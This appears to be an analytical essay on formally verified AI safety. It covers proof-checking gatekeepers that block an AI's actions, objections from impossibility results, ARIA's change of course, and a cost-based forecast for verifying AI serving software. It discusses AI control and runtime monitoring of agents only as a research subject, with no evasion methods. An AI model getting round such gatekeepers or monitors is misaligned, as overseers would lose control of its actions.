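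In one version of this plan, a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the world. The AI can be any size and work in any way, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, gives three objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds adds that treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would make the problem easier but the conclusions irrelevant. This objection depends on size, and better tools could weaken it. Omohundro accepts that verifying a transformer's weights is not practical, and offers the gatekeeper as a way to avoid having to do so. Tegmark says in *Provably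 Safe AI* (2025) that a proof checker needs only 300 lines of Python. Lean's checker is about ten times as long, but the size of the gatekeeper's checker is clearly still not the obstacle.

The objection about the world model applies as much to a gatekeeper of 300 lines as to one of 300 million. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about the initial conditions. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof based on a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

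Machines that synthesise DNA show what is at stake. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which would take a vast amount of new biology. Omohundro replies that they had in mind a list of sequences approved by a safety board. The machine would have to prove only that a requested sequence is on the list:

```
specification wanted:     the sequence harms nobody
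specification provable:   the sequence is on the approved list
```

The reply works for this case because the second specification is precise and a short program can meet it. But biologists still have to judge each sequence, and the machine rejects every harmless sequence that they haven't approved. A verified gatekeeper is therefore practical where people can list or describe acceptable actions in advance. A general assistant takes too many kinds of action for such a list.

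Research on AI agents shows a similar pattern. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. Only one approach, monitoring an agent while it runs, has demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, agents did not reliably complete tasks safely even when most of their unsafe actions were blocked. An agent changing a hotel booking, for example, might cancel the old room and then be blocked from booking the new one, leaving the traveller without a room.

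Tegmark has a more ambitious plan, in which developers would use the most powerful networks to discover algorithms and then export those algorithms as verified programs, without deploying the networks themselves. If an AI found a better way to fly a rocket to a space station, it would write the control software with a proof, and people would run that software. Tegmark reports that language models could write a program and its proof from a given specification in 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those results are from 2025, and models have since completed much longer proofs.

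Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary software to remain worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Larger verified programs could partly answer this objection, because they could hold more of what a network knows. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge, but gives no measurements. But even a very large program needs a specification, and there isn't one for tasks such as recognising a cat. The rocket is a favourable example because engineers can state in equations where it should go.

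Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that tools without goals of their own are unstable, because a few lines of code can turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying that action out. Omohundro replies that people don't need uncontrolled agents, because a system that accepts formal problems and returns proved solutions could solve anything they want solved. That may be a good reason not to build agents, but it doesn't stop anyone from building them. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore holds whatever the size of the verified software, and only control over who can use the tool would answer it.

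There are also mathematical limits that apply to programs of every size. One is in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), and a standard argument for results of this kind is short. Take any program P and build a second program:

```
Q:   run P
     if P ever stops, do something forbidden
```

Q is safe exactly when P runs forever. If we could use a rulebook to certify every safe program and no unsafe one, we could find out whether any P stops by running it while searching for a certificate for Q. Eventually, either P would stop or we would find the certificate. But Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether programs stop, so such a rulebook can't exist.

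Even a very short program can be hard to prove safe. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if they find one. Proving this program safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has remained unproven since 1742.

In a related result, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means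 that no known method for solving them stays fast as they grow. This limit depends on size, unlike the other two.

These theorems rule out a universal verifier, but they are weak arguments against proofs about particular systems. Omohundro points out that engineers don't need to certify arbitrary programs, because they can design theirs to be provable. seL4 and CompCert are examples. A gatekeeper can refuse any action that comes without a proof, though it will also refuse some safe ones. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of general intelligence is very strict, and a system with a limited job doesn't have to meet it.

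ARIA, which planned to build a gatekeeper, has since changed course. It had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part of a general-purpose system with verifiable safety guarantees, and had sought partners to use its "gatekeeper AI" in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It cancelled the first effort and redirected the second, according to its list of past calls for *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA explains on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI advanced faster than expected, and that it could no longer assume that dangerous general-purpose models would stay out of public hands. This reason differs from Dickson's, but the agency's eight new cybersecurity projects have targets that suit proof much better, including software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

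## Forecasts made so far, and how to build a better one

ARIA changed its plans because AI advanced faster than it had expected. Most public forecasts about verified software are too vague to check against events, because they give no deadline or don't define what someone must prove. A forecast can instead start from an estimate of the work required. For a model-serving system of 300,000 lines, the proof is finished in 2030 under a middle set of assumptions, but under less favourable ones a team of ten never finishes. The result depends mainly on how much time people spend on each line of specification.

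### Heiser on automatic provers

In April 2025, Heiser ended *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* by forecasting that automatic provers had "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4. Heiser meant solver-based tools such as Dafny and Verus, not language models that write proofs for Isabelle or Lean.

Taken literally, the forecast has held so far. The microkernel Atmosphere, which its developers verified with Verus later that year, comes closest to contradicting it. Atmosphere's code is nearly as long as the verified part of seL4, but Heiser judges complexity by the specification rather than the code.

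A broader claim, that no machine would soon prove anything so complex, would look much weaker now, because AlphaProof Code's agents proved four security properties of Signal's code in four weeks. That is still less than proving full functional correctness. Heiser's forecast sets no end date for "soon", so events could refute it but never confirm it.

### Kleppmann and the meaning of "mainstream"

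On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's, and thought language models might write such proofs without human guidance within a few years. He expected that people would then write specifications and stop reading AI-written code, just as programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces. Writing those specifications would become the main technical difficulty, and culture would soon hold verification back more than technology.

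The prediction about cost has done best. AlphaProof Code already searches for proofs without human help. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project by one person with a fleet of AI agents, and concludes that machine-checked proof, which is usually thought to slow development, was essential to the project's productivity. However, the person was a specialist in formal methods, and the paper does not claim that others would get the same result.

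The prediction about specifications also has support. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, so they have some interest in the conclusion, but Anthropic's and DeepMind's projects also support it.

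Whether verification has become mainstream depends on the definition. Keles wrote in November 2026 that it has, citing the number of new companies and the interest among lead developers of coding tools. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of software tenfold and that of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. But much of this verified software may have proofs of only trivial properties. When proofs took years, a researcher's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, and Keles thinks this safeguard no longer works.

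Traders on the prediction market Manifold were much more sceptical about a narrower question. In May 2026, they put *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* at 17%. The question cites Kleppmann, but it requires a verification language such as Lean or Dafny to enter the top ten of the TIOBE index, a popularity ranking of programming languages. Even if every C library had a machine-written proof about its compiled code, the language in the ranking would still be C. The market is also tiny, so its 17% is little reason to doubt Kleppmann. A better test would be how many ordinary developers routinely release code with proofs, and there is little evidence yet that many do.

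### Other forecasts

In December 2024, the median forecast among 127 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* was an 85% chance that AI could formalise any published mathematical proof before 2030. AI systems have since formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, so that forecast looks sound. But mathematicians had already agreed on what those theorems say, and most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. AI's success at formalising mathematics is weak evidence about how soon software will get one.

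Older expert opinion is less useful, because it predates language models that could write serious proofs. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 experts, including three Turing Award winners, 30 questions about the field's past, present and future. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls a fellow doctoral student predicting that nobody would ever use formal methods. Donaldson now thinks projects that used to take heroic effort might soon become common.

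*A Strange Attractor* based its expected speed-up of 3 to 10 times on results from competition mathematics and programming. AI systems solved competition mathematics problems in roughly a hundredth of the time people are allowed. In programming, one study found a 56% speed-up and another found a 19% slowdown. An optimistic extrapolation from programming gave a 20-fold speed-up within three years.

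In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a much bolder forecast, reportedly expecting verified compilers, major chips and the Linux kernel by 2027. CompCert and CakeML are already verified compilers, so he presumably meant compilers in wider use, such as GCC. For Linux, the forecast's meaning depends mostly on which properties would be proved. The forecast illustrates why Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

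If Irving meant functional correctness, the forecast will almost certainly fail. Linux is 12 doublings larger than seL4, so verifying it by the end of 2027 would require the size of verified software to double about once a month. Nobody has a specification for the whole kernel, either.

The forecast is less far-fetched if it only requires proving that Linux has no crashes or memory errors, and if each part can have its own proof. Anthropic's project needed roughly 100 to 200 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, Linux would need four to eight billion lines, or 22 to 44 times what Smith reports Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. But those proofs are about programs that process one input and exit. A kernel runs indefinitely on several processors, and devices can interrupt it at any moment.

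Linux is still far from fully verified. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a current attempt, with the company Math, Inc. and funding from the research organisation RAND, to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux, or about one line in every 33,000 of the kernel. The code performs the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and the team wants to prove that it is memory-safe and follows the protocol's specification.

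### A forecast built from costs

Costs allow a forecast with a definite target, property and date. Suppose a team wants to prove the functional correctness of a serving engine. Its work has two parts:

```
human hours   =  N × s × h
machine cost  =  N × p × c
```

N is the number of lines of code, s the lines of specification per line of code, and h the human hours per line of specification. These hours include writing and reviewing the specification and helping agents that get stuck. The letter p stands for lines of proof per line of code, and c for the machine cost of each line of proof.

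Suppose the team has ten people, who together work 17,600 hours a year, and $2 million a year for computing. People and machines can work at the same time, so the work takes as long as the slower of the two. Let t be the number of years the work takes if the code never changes.

Real code does change, and the team must then redo part of its work. If a share u of the code changes each year, and a changed line takes as much work as a new one, the time becomes:

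```
years  =  −ln(1 − u × t) / u
```

If t is two years and u is 20%, the team needs about two and a half years to finish. If t is five years or more, the team never finishes, because verified code goes out of date as fast as the team can verify more.

The inputs below are illustrations, but the hand-proved record gives some idea of reasonable values.

**Specification per line of code.** seL4 has 0.65 lines of abstract specification for every verified line of C, and HACL* has about 0.1. A serving engine's top-level specification is short, which suggests a low ratio, but its file formats, scheduling and access rules each need a specification too.

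**Human hours per line of specification.** The specifications and refinement proofs of seL4 took about four hours per line of abstract specification. Sergey's saving on Move would reduce that to about one hour. Writing seL4's specifications alone took about 11 minutes (0.2 hours) per line, which is a reasonable figure if agents need no help with proofs. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than Anthony Hall suggests in a 1990 article, which calls the mathematics of specification "easy".

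seL4 had 22 lines of proof per line of code, for a program of 7,500 lines that could not be split into independent parts. Under the square rule, an engine made of independent parts of that size also needs 22. The ratio rises to 88 if each part has 30,000 lines, and to 220 if each has 75,000.

**Machine cost per line of proof.** In lf-lean, the models wrote 33 lines for every line in the final count. If a line takes 15 tokens and a million tokens cost $20 (both invented figures), each final line costs about one cent. The slower cases use a higher cost per line to cover reading the code and harder proofs.

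**Share of code changed each year.** The median project in Hatton and colleagues' data grew by 21% a year. Serving engines may well change faster, since developers keep adding optimisations and support for new models.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Specification per line of code | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Human hours per line of specification | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
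| Proof per line of code | 220 | 88 | 22 |
| Machine cost per line of proof | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Code changed each year | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Human work, without changes | 111 person-years | 20 person-years | 3.4 person-years |
| Machine cost, without changes | $16.5 million | $1.3 million | $66,000 |
| Finished if the code is frozen | early 2039 | early 2030 | spring 2028 |
| Finished if the code changes | never | August 2030 | spring 2028 |

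The dates assume that the team spends 2027 building tools and starts on the engine in January 2028. The seL4 team spent nine person-years on reusable tools, about a year's work for ten people. A serving engine also needs a mathematical model of the GPU. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that the company SF-Tensor is building one in Lean for PTX, an intermediate language for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's own software translates PTX into machine code, so users would still have to trust that translation.

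The slow and fast cases are extreme, because every input is unfavourable in one and favourable in the other. The formula also assumes steady progress, but a real team could get stuck, as happened in *Vero*, where a few missing invariants often blocked many proofs at once.

### Which input moves the date most

The next table starts from the middle case, which ends in August 2030, and changes one input at a time.

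| Input changed | With its slow value | With its fast value |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per line of specification | never | February 2029 |
| Specification per line of code | late 2038 | September 2028 |
| Machine cost per line of proof | spring 2033 | no change |
| Code changed each year | early 2031 | spring 2030 |
| Proof per line of code | no change | no change |

Human hours per line of specification matter most. Code size, specification per line of code and hours per line of specification are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them delays the result to mid-2036. If the code never changed, the same doubling would add only two years. Frequent code changes therefore magnify the effect of every other error in the forecast.

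Machine costs matter much less because the pace depends on people in all three cases. The exception is an engine that can't be divided. Under the square rule, it would need 880 lines of proof per line of code, and the proof would cost $13.2 million. A team with $2 million a year for computing would never finish. With $20 million a year, the pace would again depend on people, and the date would return to August 2030. A rich company can buy more computing quickly, but it may struggle to find more people who can write and review specifications.

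Reducing the amount of software to verify would help more than reducing the effort each proof takes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that only run models, with minimal features and formal methods for the most critical components. If the serving software had only 30,000 lines, the team could finish verifying it by March 2028, even with the other assumptions at their middle values. RAND also proposes keeping the software fixed, which would remove most of the upkeep. The centres would be less flexible because of their limited connectivity, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most commercial providers would find fixed software hard to accept.

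### Comparison with the old size curve

The hand-proved record gives much later dates. The largest program proved functionally correct would reach 300,000 lines in 2056 if its size doubled every 8.9 years from seL4's 7,500 verified lines in 2009. Even the 5.2-year doubling time, which depends on the doubtful figure for KIT, gives 2037. The middle case would require the record to double about every nine months from today's 10,000 lines.

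So far there is no sign of growth that fast in functionally correct code. The cost-based forecast is earlier because it assumes a well-funded team starts work now on a large target, whereas the old curve reflects decades in which few people tried. The old curve deserves more weight if such a team seems unlikely. But it doesn't account for AI-written proofs, so 2056 is probably far too late if anybody makes a serious attempt.

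### What to watch

Human hours per line of verified code would be the most useful indicator. It combines the two most influential inputs, specification per line and hours per line of specification. seL4 took about 2.7 hours per line by hand, and the middle case assumes 0.12. The other middle assumptions turn each reading into a date:

| Human hours per line of code | Serving engine finished |
|---|---|
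| 0.06 | February 2029 |
| 0.12 | August 2030 |
| 0.24 | mid-2036 |
| 0.3 or more | never, with ten people |

Galois' WireGuard project could provide early evidence if the team publishes its hours. For 1,200 lines, the middle case implies 144 hours of human work and the slow case implies 780. A small project has proportionally more overhead, so the time spent on reusable tools should be counted separately.

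Larger tests could come from five programs that A Strange Attractor suggested verifying: the compression library zlib, the data-transfer library libcurl, Linux's hypervisor KVM, the database SQLite, and Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for Amazon's cloud. The essay's square rule and the middle case give very different predictions. The table leaves out tools and later changes.

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years by the square rule, with a tenfold speed-up | Person-years in the middle case |
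|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 50 | 3.4 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 61 | 3.8 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | 444 | 10 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 450 | 10 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 487 | 11 |

If ten people fully verified Firecracker in less than a year, the square rule would clearly be wrong about human effort. OpenNET's report that Claude proved that Linux's version of zlib meets its standard is encouraging, but the report doesn't give the hours people spent, and Linux includes only part of the library.

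Other measurements should also shift the forecast:

- **The largest functionally correct program.** The middle case requires a record of about 40,000 lines by mid-2028. If nothing has passed 20,000 lines by then, the forecast should move towards the slow case.
- **Trusted lines per line of code.** If the theorem is still strong, a figure near 0.1 for a complete serving engine would support a date in 2028. One near 0.65 would support the late 2030s.
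- **Time to re-prove after a change.** Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of proof work. If agents could make such repairs in days without human help, the middle case would improve only to early 2030, but the slow case would get a date, early 2039. If repairs still take months, nobody should expect a verified version of a fast-changing engine.
- **A tested model of GPU instructions.** The forecast allows one year for this and the other tools. Each further year without a usable model delays all the dates by a year, however good the provers become.
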